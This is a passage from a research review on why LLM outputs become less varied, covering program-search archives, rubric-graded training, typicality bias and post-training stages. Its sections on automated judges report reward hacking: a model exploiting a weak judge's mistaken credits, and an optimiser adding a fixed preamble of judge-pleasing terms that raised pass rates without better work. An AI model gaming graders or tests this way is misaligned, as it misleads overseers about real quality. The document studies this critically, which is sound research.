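Migration delays a takeover but does not prevent it. On a ring of six islands, a successful line of programs needs three migrations to reach the farthest island, so it could be on every island after nine generations. The grid then gives some protection, because newcomers can displace only weaker programs in their own cells. *RankEvolve* also bars programs from migrating more than once, which limits duplicates.

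The grid can influence the model as well as the choice of parent. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) explains that OpenEvolve, an open-source system for program search, gives the model the program to modify and a few others from the grid as inspiration. The prompt that worked best in *DivAlgo* also included other solutions, but with an instruction to avoid them.

### Results from recent systems

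The designers of these systems mostly want variety because it helps the search find higher scores. *RankEvolve* gives the usual reason, that always modifying the best program would soon stall the search. *Digital Red Queen* tested this by replacing its grid with a single cell, so that only the best program survived. The search did significantly worse in each round, especially in later rounds. Preserving variety can therefore help a search reach high scores, at least in a game where programs have to beat varied opponents.

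A successful search does not by itself show that the archive was responsible. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) cites the finding that AlphaEvolve, the closed-source system that inspired OpenEvolve, matched the best known result on many of 67 mathematical problems and improved on some. Those results depend on the model, the evaluator and the amount of computing, as well as on how the system stores programs.

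*Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measures variety directly on HumanEval. It sorts programs into a grid by meaning, measured with text embeddings, and by length, complexity and whether they use loops, recursion, a functional style or a library. Its system evolves a short string of numbers that steers the model towards unexplored cells. This filled 41% of the grid, compared with 28% for an earlier method, QDAIF. Plain MAP-Elites filled 18%, no more than ordinary sampling, which filled 19%. An archive can only keep the variety that the model produces, so it may add little unless something pushes the model to write different programs.

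The coverage percentages may include a great many programs that fail their tests. The grid had 1,024 cells, so 41% is about 420 of them, but Guo and colleagues also report that the scores in the grid add up to 26.3. A program scored 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing, so if both figures describe the same grid, only about 26 cells contain a working program. Guo and colleagues do not explain the difference.

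Programs that pass the same tests may still behave differently. Guo and colleagues show four ways to find the elements that two lists have in common, all of which pass the tests. Given [1, 1] and [1], the set-based and library versions return one 1, while the recursive and functional versions return two. Whether this difference is useful variety or a bug depends on what the function is for, and the tests evidently don't determine which result is correct.

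A designer can also avoid choosing features. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolves the prompts, tools and control code around a coding model and scores each candidate for working code and for security. It replaces the grid with several weightings of these two goals, and for each weighting it keeps the candidate with the smallest loss. A candidate's loss is its largest weighted shortfall from the best scores seen so far.

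Suppose the best scores so far are 0.8 for working code and 0.6 for security. Candidate A scores 0.8 and 0.4, while candidate B scores 0.6 and 0.6. If working code has a weight of 0.8 and security 0.2, A's loss is 0.04 and B's is 0.16, so A keeps the place for that weighting. B keeps the place for the reversed weighting. Both survive because they are good at different things, whatever their code looks like. But if one candidate leads on both goals, it can win under every weighting. Yu and colleagues let a new candidate take at most two places, which slows its spread.

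They also found that, across their candidates, the distance between two versions of the code was essentially uncorrelated with the difference in their scores. Comparing syntax trees was the most informative measure they tried, because it ignores cosmetic rewrites. Their candidates are whole repositories, in which changing one line of a prompt can alter everything the system does, so the result may not hold for short programs. For repositories like these, an archive sorted by length or edit distance could fill up with code that looks different but performs the same.

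## What happens to text written for automated judges

Developers can test a program by running it, but they can't check an essay or a piece of medical advice that way. To train a model on open-ended questions, they often have a language model grade the answers. The answers may improve, or the model being trained may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes and the gaps in its rubric.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

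Training against a rubric starts with a prompt and a list of criteria, each with a weight wₖ. The model writes several answers, and the judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion (gₖ = 1) or not (gₖ = 0). A program then combines the verdicts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

R = [Σ wₖgₖ (positive weights) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (negative weights)] / Σ |wₖ|,

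where positive weights are for things an answer should contain and negative weights for things it should avoid.

Suppose answers to a question about fever are graded on three criteria: "names dehydration as a risk and says when to see a doctor" (weight 5), "gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol" (weight 3) and "recommends antibiotics for a virus" (weight −2). An answer that meets the first, omits the dose and does not recommend antibiotics scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

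Suppose the four answers in a GRPO group each deserve 0.2, but the judge wrongly credits one with meeting the first criterion. That answer scores 0.7 and gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had met the criterion.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions and on science questions. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the judges' verdicts against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which was used in training.

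On answers from the original model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of verdicts in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. When it disagreed, it usually passed an answer that the panel had failed, which is an error a model can learn to exploit. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts were mistaken passes and 4.4% were mistaken fails.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

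| Subject | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share can rise without more mistakes, because real gains become rarer as a model approaches its limit. But GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so much of the later increase was not real improvement. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, support this. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still rising at the end. Larger Qwen models trained with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, showed the same pattern.

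The panel also consists of language models, so it may make some of the same errors as the training judges. But its members agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another. Each combination of judge and subject had only one training run, so the exact percentages could change in a repeat.

The researchers sorted 53,447 mistaken credits into three kinds. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In the fever example, it might name dehydration but not say when to see a doctor. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer didn't state, for example by treating "drink plenty of water" as a warning about dehydration. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but missed the specific point, as when it said "take paracetamol as directed" but the criterion required the maximum dose. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many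 of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

### Accurate marking of an incomplete rubric

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

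The weighting of the rubrics may explain why. Across 12,956 criteria, about 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. About 9% was for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. With those weights, the rise adds about 0.13 to the score and the fall subtracts less than 0.002. The answers also grew longer and contained more false claims. The link between the weighting and these changes is only a correlation, because the researchers did not train a model on a rebalanced rubric.

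The verdicts without a rubric also come from models, and no person rated the answers as a whole. Some of the preference for the original model may be a preference for shorter answers, but the drop in factual correctness is harder to explain by taste. Overall quality also fell less when a better judge used the same rubric. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

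Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure whether the answers became more alike, but a rubric that lists the facts an answer should include could well push every answer towards the same facts.

### Instructions rewritten to suit a judge

A system can also learn a judge's preferences without any change to the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that review contracts, check legal compliance or assess code. One language model diagnoses an agent's failures, another rewrites the agent's instructions, and the system keeps the new version if the pass rate does not fall.

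In the compliance tests, the agent had to find a faulty clause and explain the fault. An automated judge then compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. In one case, the agent and the reviewer both objected to a revenue target in a services agreement. The agent argued that a contractor can't deliver a revenue target, while the reviewer had written that the agreement was the wrong kind of contract. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase.

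The optimiser found this weakness and had the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding faults. The higher rate is therefore no sign of better reviews, though the preamble may have corrected some marks that were too low. The preamble both gamed the judge and made the text less varied, because every explanation now opened the same way.

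The report has one author and covers one family of models, and each figure comes from a single run. Each compliance suite has fewer than 20 cases, so 23.1% can only mean 3 out of 13. No whole number out of 13 gives 80%, so the two rates probably come from different numbers of cases. The example shows that matching a judge's phrasing can raise a score a great deal, but not how often this happens.

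In a larger suite of 100 contracts, optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 contracts it used and by 10.5 points, or two contracts, on the 19 it did not. The same judge marked both groups, so the comparison could show whether the gain came from memorising contracts, but not whether it came from wording that suits the judge.

### Six attempts to calibrate a judge

Wahi also tried to correct a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 and often scored it too highly. The judge gave 4 for robustness to a service that never released its memory and would eventually crash. A human expert had rated the service 1. The judge also gave 4 to a library that had passwords in its code and silently discarded errors, which the judge described as defensive error handling.

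In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning usable scores, and the software recorded a 3 each time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the experts' ratings than the judge's scores had been. The system then selected the placeholder as the best version of the rubric.

Wahi later made six attempts on 54 code repositories:

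| Attempt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Original rubric | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2. Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3. Score limit for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4. Extra reasoning steps to verify the score | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5. Score limit for unclosed subscriptions | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6. Explanation before the score instead of after it | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting a rubric soon stops helping and that changing the order of the output works better. A judge that gives its score first may use the explanation to justify that score. The evidence is thin, because the sixth version matched only three more repositories than the first.

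It is also unclear how well any version agrees with people. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model had scored the other 39. One version matched 12 of the engineers' 15 scores (80%) while Wahi was tuning it on those repositories. Across all 54, it matched 28 scores. If it still matched those 12, it matched only 16 of the model's 39 scores (41%).

### Why familiar text scores well

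Many judges may prefer familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people who rate answers favour typical ones, a tendency it calls typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have come across before and to believe text that is easy to read. Models trained on human ratings could pick up the same preference.

Zhang and colleagues represent a biased score as

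r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + noise,

where r_true is real quality, π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model writes y, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Optimising for a score biased towards common answers raises the odds between two equally good answers to a power γ greater than 1, which makes the more common answer even more likely. An unbiased score would leave those odds unchanged.

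The test for bias towards typical text used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. People tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful, and α, the measure of this preference, was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model measured typicality. However, equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear text may also be more typical, so α may partly reflect real differences in quality.

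With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, two equally good jokes that start at 60% and 40% would end at 94% and 6%. This probably overstates the effect, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. If the score rewards the average per token, a 20-token joke gives γ = 1.3 and final shares of 63% and 37%. But with β as low as 0.001, the first joke's share would still end close to 100%.

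The HelpSteer test concerns human raters, so it is only indirect evidence for the same claim about automated judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) provides part of the link by connecting the biases of reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences, with patterns in their training data. Training these models on extra examples that penalised the features they favoured reduced their average miscalibration by 6.9%. This modest reduction suggests that the training data explains some of the bias.

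Zhang and colleagues recommend asking the model for several answers together with their probabilities. In creative writing, this produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from asking for one at a time. The probabilities may not cause this gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this method with a plain request for many answers, using simple questions. With up to 20 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 67% of the possible answers and the request with probabilities covered 62%.

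### Judges and equally good answers

A score can also narrow the range of output if it favours some answers over others that people like just as much. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts. They compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models, four automated judges and 56 language models. For the language models, the score was how predictable the model found each answer. All three types of score tracked human ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them.

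Some of this drop would occur even with a good judge, because small errors in the human ratings or in the scores affect the ranking more when answers barely differ in quality. But the result still matters for training. If people like two metaphors equally and the judge consistently scores one slightly higher, GRPO can turn that small difference into a strong preference for it.

Jiang and colleagues also found that sampling more randomly did not remove the repetition described earlier. Under a method designed to increase variety, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.8. The 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight different models on average.

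Larger models also tended to repeat themselves more. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of prompts with an average similarity above 0.9 rose from 1% for the smallest model to 48% for the largest. The smallest model may seem more varied partly because it makes more mistakes. Like the study's other comparisons, this one does not isolate the effect of a judge.

### Rewarding variety in stories

Developers can also include variety in the score. Fiction is a natural test because a story can be good and still resemble many others. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research on recurring names, such as Elara in Gemma's output and Elias in other models' output. The name Elara doesn't make any single story worse, but a reader who asks for ten stories may want a different heroine in each.

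In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained two models, of 8 and 9 billion parameters, to write more varied stories. They first trained the models further on published fiction, then used GRPO with groups of ten stories per prompt and a two-part reward.

The quality part averages three yes-or-no checks on whether the story follows the prompt, is complete and contains no commentary about itself. Badly flawed text gets −1. The variety part averages scores for genre, tone, style and names. A story gets the variety part only if it passes at least two of the three quality checks, so the model cannot raise its score by writing unusual nonsense.

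The name score depends on how many of the ten stories share each name. If a story has n names and gₖ stories contain the k-th, the score is

[1 − (1/n) Σ (gₖ − 1)/9]⁵.

A story whose names appear in no other story scores 1. A story with two names, one of which is Elara and appears in six of the ten stories, scores about 0.20. The full version of the score limits the effect of adding many names.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, along with two earlier methods, DQO and DDPO. Distance is the average difference in meaning between stories, measured with embeddings.

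| Version | Quality | Variety score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.922 | 0.378 | 0.125 |
| After training on fiction | 0.742 | 0.570 | 0.174 |
| After fiction and the two-part reward | 0.990 | 0.705 | 0.226 |
| DQO | 0.983 | 0.380 | 0.135 |
| DDPO | 0.534 | 0.638 | 0.236 |

Variety rose without any loss of measured quality. Human stories written for the same prompts had a distance of 0.297, and training brought the model much closer to that figure. The quality score measured whether a story was coherent, complete and on topic, not how well it was written. Nearly all of the gain in measured quality came from completeness, which rose from 0.73 to 0.99 and was part of the reward.

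Human ratings are a better check. Three people rated sets of five stories for 30 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. The new method averaged 4.02 for quality and 3.87 for variety. DQO averaged 4.01 for quality and 2.82 for variety, and DDPO averaged 1.79 and 2.95. The raters did not score the original model, but DQO is a rough substitute because the two had almost the same automated variety score. On that basis, people did notice the added variety.

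A reward for variety, like any other score, is limited by what it measures. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos rewarded distance in meaning instead of genre, tone, style and names, that distance rose to 0.230, but the style score fell to 0.237, below the original model's 0.291. The extra training on fiction also mattered as much as the reward. Without it, the two-part reward raised the overall variety score only from 0.378 to 0.447.

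## How much of the narrowing comes from the score and how much from the training data

The short-story experiment suggests that uniform output can have more than one cause. A model that always writes the library version of `all_even` may do so because that version scored well during training, because most of the examples it learned to imitate were library calls, or because the base model (the model before either kind of training) already tended to write it. The remedy depends on the cause, since a new reward won't help much if the uniformity came from the examples.

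### Three training routes from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 versions of Olmo 3 from three training routes. Olmo 3 is a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions.

The Think and Instruct routes have the same three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a program can check. Think is fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked solutions from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct is fine-tuned on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning to the base model.

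Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories. They measured variety in wording, differences in meaning, contradictions between answers and the Vendi score. Their main measure, semantic diversity, is one minus the average similarity in meaning between answers. The table shows how much each training stage changed semantic diversity, as a percentage of the base model's.

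| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

On these figures, imitation accounts for all of the net loss in Think and more than half of it in Instruct. But Instruct started from Think after supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model. At that point Think had 38% of the original diversity left, and training on the broader examples raised this to 62%. Changing the examples therefore restored a good deal of variety without any change in reward. Karouzos and colleagues recommend imitating more than one or two models. This seems sensible, but no run changed only the number of models imitated, and the two sets of examples differ in other ways too. For instance, the Instruct set leaves out the written reasoning.

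The effect of a training stage also depends on what came before it. DPO removed 37% of the diversity that Instruct still had, but only 11% of what was left in Think. Some of Instruct's preference pairs came from a GPT model's judgements, so automated scoring may have caused part of its larger loss.

Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could also have made the answers more alike. Suppressing the reasoning did not make code or mathematics more varied. The researchers report the same for every task, but their table shows that the diversity of Reddit post summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse. A judge preferred them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%.

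### What the rewards changed

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that rewards do little harm to variety, because in most of these runs the reward had little effect of any kind, and training that barely changes a model will also barely change its variety. The base model solved 56% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and the RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61%. On MBPP, the base model scored 23.9% and the RL-Zero models scored 24% to 25%.

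The study's best test of a code reward on its own is inconclusive. In that test, one version with longer training on code did improve on HumanEval, from 1.6% to 66.5%. The semantic diversity of its correct programs was 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model, but the base model solved only 23 of the 164 problems in any of 16 attempts, so its diversity figure comes from very few problems. A measure of program structure changed little, from 0.590 to 0.576. The trained version also scored only 25.4% on MBPP, so much of its gain on HumanEval may have come from learning the expected answer format.

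The clearest narrowing under a reward occurred in Instruct's last stage, reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, diversity among correct answers fell from 0.137 to 0.074, while accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%. Part of that fall reversed an increase from DPO, which had just raised diversity from 0.098 to 0.137, but diversity ended well below where it was before DPO. A correctness reward can evidently make correct answers less varied on some tasks, even though its average effect is small, as it was in the programming experiments by Le Bronnec and colleagues.

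Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that rewards for code narrow output more than other rewards do. The original RL-Zero model for code kept 88% of the base model's diversity, while the instruction-following model kept 99%. But on the eight tasks outside code and reasoning, the code model trained for longer kept about 94%, compared with about 85% for the original. If the reward were causing the loss, longer training should have reduced diversity further.

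### Wrong answers removed and correct answers lost

A model that stops making mistakes will produce less varied output even if its correct answers are as varied as before. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice, once among all answers (Dₐ) and once among correct answers only (D_c). The share of the fall that is real narrowing is then

(D_c before − D_c after) / (Dₐ before − Dₐ after).

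The table applies this to the finished models on MBPP and on IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check.

| Task and model | All answers | Correct answers | Real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Think | 0.349 → 0.196 | 0.333 → 0.187 | 95% |
| IFEval, Instruct | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MBPP, Think | 0.291 → 0.089 | 0.196 → 0.064 | 65% |
| MBPP, Instruct | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |

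In their text, the researchers give lower shares for real narrowing, 83.4% of the loss on IFEval and 38% on MBPP, perhaps because these figures cover a different set of models. Real narrowing accounts for most of the loss on IFEval by either calculation, but its share on MBPP could be anywhere from just over a third to about two-thirds. On HumanEval, where nearly all the base model's answers were wrong, the researchers put it at less than 10%.

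These shares are also rough because diversity among correct answers can be measured only when a model answers the same prompt correctly at least twice. The base model's figure therefore covers only the problems it could solve, while the trained models' figures cover more. If easy problems have fewer distinct solutions, the comparison understates the narrowing.

The results for program structure are similarly mixed. One measure compares fragments of the programs' syntax trees and runs from 0 (identical programs) to 1 (nothing in common). Among correct MBPP programs, it fell from 0.927 to 0.590 for Think and to 0.693 for Instruct. On HumanEval, it fell from 0.590 to 0.531 for Think and was almost unchanged at 0.593 for Instruct.

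### Better stories of fewer kinds

Quality and variety conflicted most in creative writing. Sixteen stories by the base model had a Vendi score of 6.9, equivalent to about seven completely different stories. The score was about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Yet a GPT-4.1 mini judge chose each trained model's story over the base model's in 97.3% of comparisons. In Think's stories, diversity of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

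Most of the change came from imitation during supervised fine-tuning. After that stage alone, the Vendi scores were down to 2.9 and 3.2, and the judge preferred the trained models' stories 96.8% and 93.1% of the time. RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons, as expected, since their training had no reward for writing.

The win rates don't show that better stories have to be more alike. The base model had not been trained to follow prompts, so it was a weak opponent. The judge also compared stories one pair at a time, so it could not penalise a model for repeating itself across stories.

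### Preferences already in the base model

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace uniformity back to the base model. They asked base versions of Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 to complete a sentence beginning "Here is a metaphor about time" and got varied answers. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before that sentence, as an assistant might, 87% of Llama's metaphors compared time to a river, while 85% of Olmo's and 76% of Qwen's compared it to a thief. Adding those few words to the prompt made the answers converge strongly without any further training.

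The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated topics to teach the format. Across five test topics, the most common image for each made up 39% of the metaphors on average. When they added one training example per topic with that image, the average rose to 69%. When they instead added an implausible image, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it, and the usual image still made up 32%.

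Fortier and colleagues go too far in concluding that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. In a further test, five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough for the model to learn it. Commercial training sets contain far more examples and can repeat a pattern far more often.

Stories provide evidence that later training data can introduce a habit. Hamilton and Mimno sampled 20,000 stories from four models for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) and found that 11 words, including Elias, Elara and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of them. These words are uncommon in published literature and in the text used to train base models, but they occur in preference data that all current models have probably used. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training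 data. This does not prove that the data caused the pattern, but the base model is a less likely source for Elias than for the river.

Imitation can change variety even when the examples are a fair sample. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained thousands of small models on artificial languages whose true variety was known. The starting model and the number of examples partly determined whether the trained models were less or more varied than the language.

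### Where the two accounts agree

Karouzos and colleagues and Fortier and colleagues both find that Olmo 3's answers are already similar to one another after supervised fine-tuning, before any explicit reward is used. In Fortier and colleagues' test of open-ended requests, the average similarity of Olmo 3 7B's answers was 0.79 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.82 after DPO and 0.83 after reinforcement learning. DPO had a larger effect on Tülu 3 8B, raising similarity from 0.71 to 0.80. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. The stage that narrows answers most therefore seems to vary between models.

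Karouzos and colleagues argue that the mix of examples used in supervised fine-tuning largely determines when variety disappears and how sharply, while Fortier and colleagues argue that the examples mostly bring out preferences the base model already had. Both could be right if the base model already favours a few outputs and later training determines which one dominates. For example, Olmo's base model tended to call time a thief, but the sample metaphors that Fortier and colleagues publish from its three trained stages all compare time to a river.

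The prompting results also affect how to interpret the 62% loss, because a base model's diversity depends heavily on its prompt. If Karouzos and colleagues had used a prompt that made the base model answer like an assistant, its output might have been less diverse, and supervised fine-tuning would then have appeared to remove less diversity.

### Scores that act through the examples

Scores may also cause some of the loss of variety during imitation. DeepSeek's developers used reinforcement learning to train R1, one of the two models that Think imitates. If that training narrowed R1's answers, Think would have learned from the narrower set, and the loss would be counted as an effect of the data. Developers also select training examples by score, as Fujii and colleagues did when they dropped Python files with low Pylint scores. Even a base model may have learned from material shaped by scores,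 and Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 converged so readily because its early training included text in the style of instructions and answers. The stage-by-stage figures for Olmo 3 therefore give a low estimate of the total effect of scores.

These results are also weak evidence about maintainability, which neither study rewarded. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning mostly rewarded things that a program can verify, such as correct mathematical answers and passing tests. In theory, a pass/fail reward leaves the balance between two correct styles unchanged, while a graded style score favours one of them. A maintainability reward could therefore reduce the variety of programs much more than these rewards did. The figures from Karouzos and colleagues come from a single model family at one size, so the balance between the causes may be different in larger models. Fortier and colleagues compared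 the stages in models of up to 70 billion parameters but left out the base models, so their comparison cannot show how much variety supervised fine-tuning removed.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, offer a partial template for separating the effect of the score from that of the training data. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural difference such as individualism and collectivism, and trained separate copies of a model towards each side. The trained side came to dominate under supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback, even when the original model had leaned the other way. Because supervised fine-tuning only imitates examples, this result shows that imitation alone was enough to make one side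 dominate.

The models also became worse at giving the opposite answer when asked to, more so with a weaker KL penalty. But Dierking and colleagues used DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning only on Llama 3.1, so they cannot tell which method narrows a given model most.

For maintainability, a researcher could start with one base model and a large collection of human solutions, sorted by approach. The experiment would need three starting points: the base model, a copy fine-tuned on a random sample of the solutions, and a copy fine-tuned on an equal number with the highest maintainability scores. Each would then go through reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

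1. passing the tests
2. passing the tests, with a small bonus for a high maintainability score
3. passing the tests, with an equal bonus for a low maintainability score

Running each combination three times would take 27 runs. The researcher would compare the mix of approaches among correct programs before and after training, using the same problems and the same number of programs. The difference in results between random and high-scoring examples would measure a score's effect through the training data, and the difference between the first and second rewards would measure its direct effect.

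The third reward, which reverses the bonus, shows whether the score determines which style wins. Suppose library calls make up 30% of correct `all_even` programs before reinforcement learning. If they end at 35% with tests alone, 90% with the normal bonus and 5% with the reversed one, the score is causing the shift. If they end at 85%, 90% and 80%, the model moves towards library calls whichever style the score rewards, and changing the maintainability metric would do little to bring the other versions back.

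## Whether narrower output does worse on new tasks

A model that writes fewer kinds of program may still write good ones, so any harm is likely to appear later. "Generalising poorly" can mean that a model fails on unfamiliar inputs, gains little from extra attempts, writes code that is hard to extend, or fails on the same inputs as other copies of itself. Narrowing contributes to each of these in a different way.

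### Unfamiliar inputs

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that counts against a simple link between variety and performance on new inputs. The experiment compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score comes from a model trained on human preferences. Both methods started from LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

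The researchers trained some models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They trained others to follow instructions and tested them on two sets of unfamiliar instructions, the harder of which had several steps in each request. They used GPT-4 to compare every answer with a reference answer.

RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on every test set, familiar or not. The drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar inputs was about the same for both methods on news articles and the easier instructions, but much smaller for RLHF on the multi-step instructions.

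Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs to measure variety. The RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning than the fine-tuned model's, but a measure of how often summaries contradicted one another showed no real difference. Initial measurements on the instruction-following models also showed no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because the measures suit short texts. The clearest loss of variety and the clearest gain on new inputs therefore come from different tasks. In summarisation, the RLHF model was narrower and still did better on unfamiliar articles, but this does not mean that narrowing helped. GPT-4 also judged one answer at a time, so repetition across answers did not lower the RLHF model's score.

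Kirk and colleagues then tried to recover the variety by strengthening the KL penalty. Performance fell, as they expected, but the variety of answers to the same prompt fell too, so there was no simple trade-off between the two. The drop in variety is also hard to reconcile with the formula for the optimum, in which a larger β keeps the output closer to the starting mix.

A better test of whether reduced variety causes worse results on new tasks would change only the variety. Le Bronnec and colleagues came close to this by adding a diversity term to a correctness reward. On unseen contest problems, the term helped a little when the model had several attempts, but had no clear benefit when it had only one. These problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so they were a milder test than the move from Reddit to news.

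On this evidence, narrowing accompanies training that often improves performance on new inputs, and there is little sign that it causes failures there. Gaming the tests is a more direct cause of failure, because a program that returns memorised answers to known tests fails on everything else, even if the model can write it in many different ways. The choice of benchmark can also mislead, as the correctness losses that Kadam measured on HumanEval+ did not recur on fresh contests.

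### Extra attempts

Variety matters more when a system can try again. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, cite Yue and colleagues (2025) and several other studies for the finding that reinforcement learning can lower pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, when k is large, such as 512. The trained model solves more problems with a single attempt, but the model it started from solves more when both get enough attempts.

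Suppose, for example, that before training a model solves each of 70 problems on 20% of its attempts and each of another 30 on 1%. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 63.0% |
| 16 | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| 512 | 99.8% | 82.0% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the starting model is better for someone who can make 512 attempts and reliably recognise a correct answer.

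Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems and counted how many problems each run solved at least once during training. They compared this with the same number of samples from the models before this training. The models being trained solved problems faster at first, but by the end they had solved fewer than the original models.

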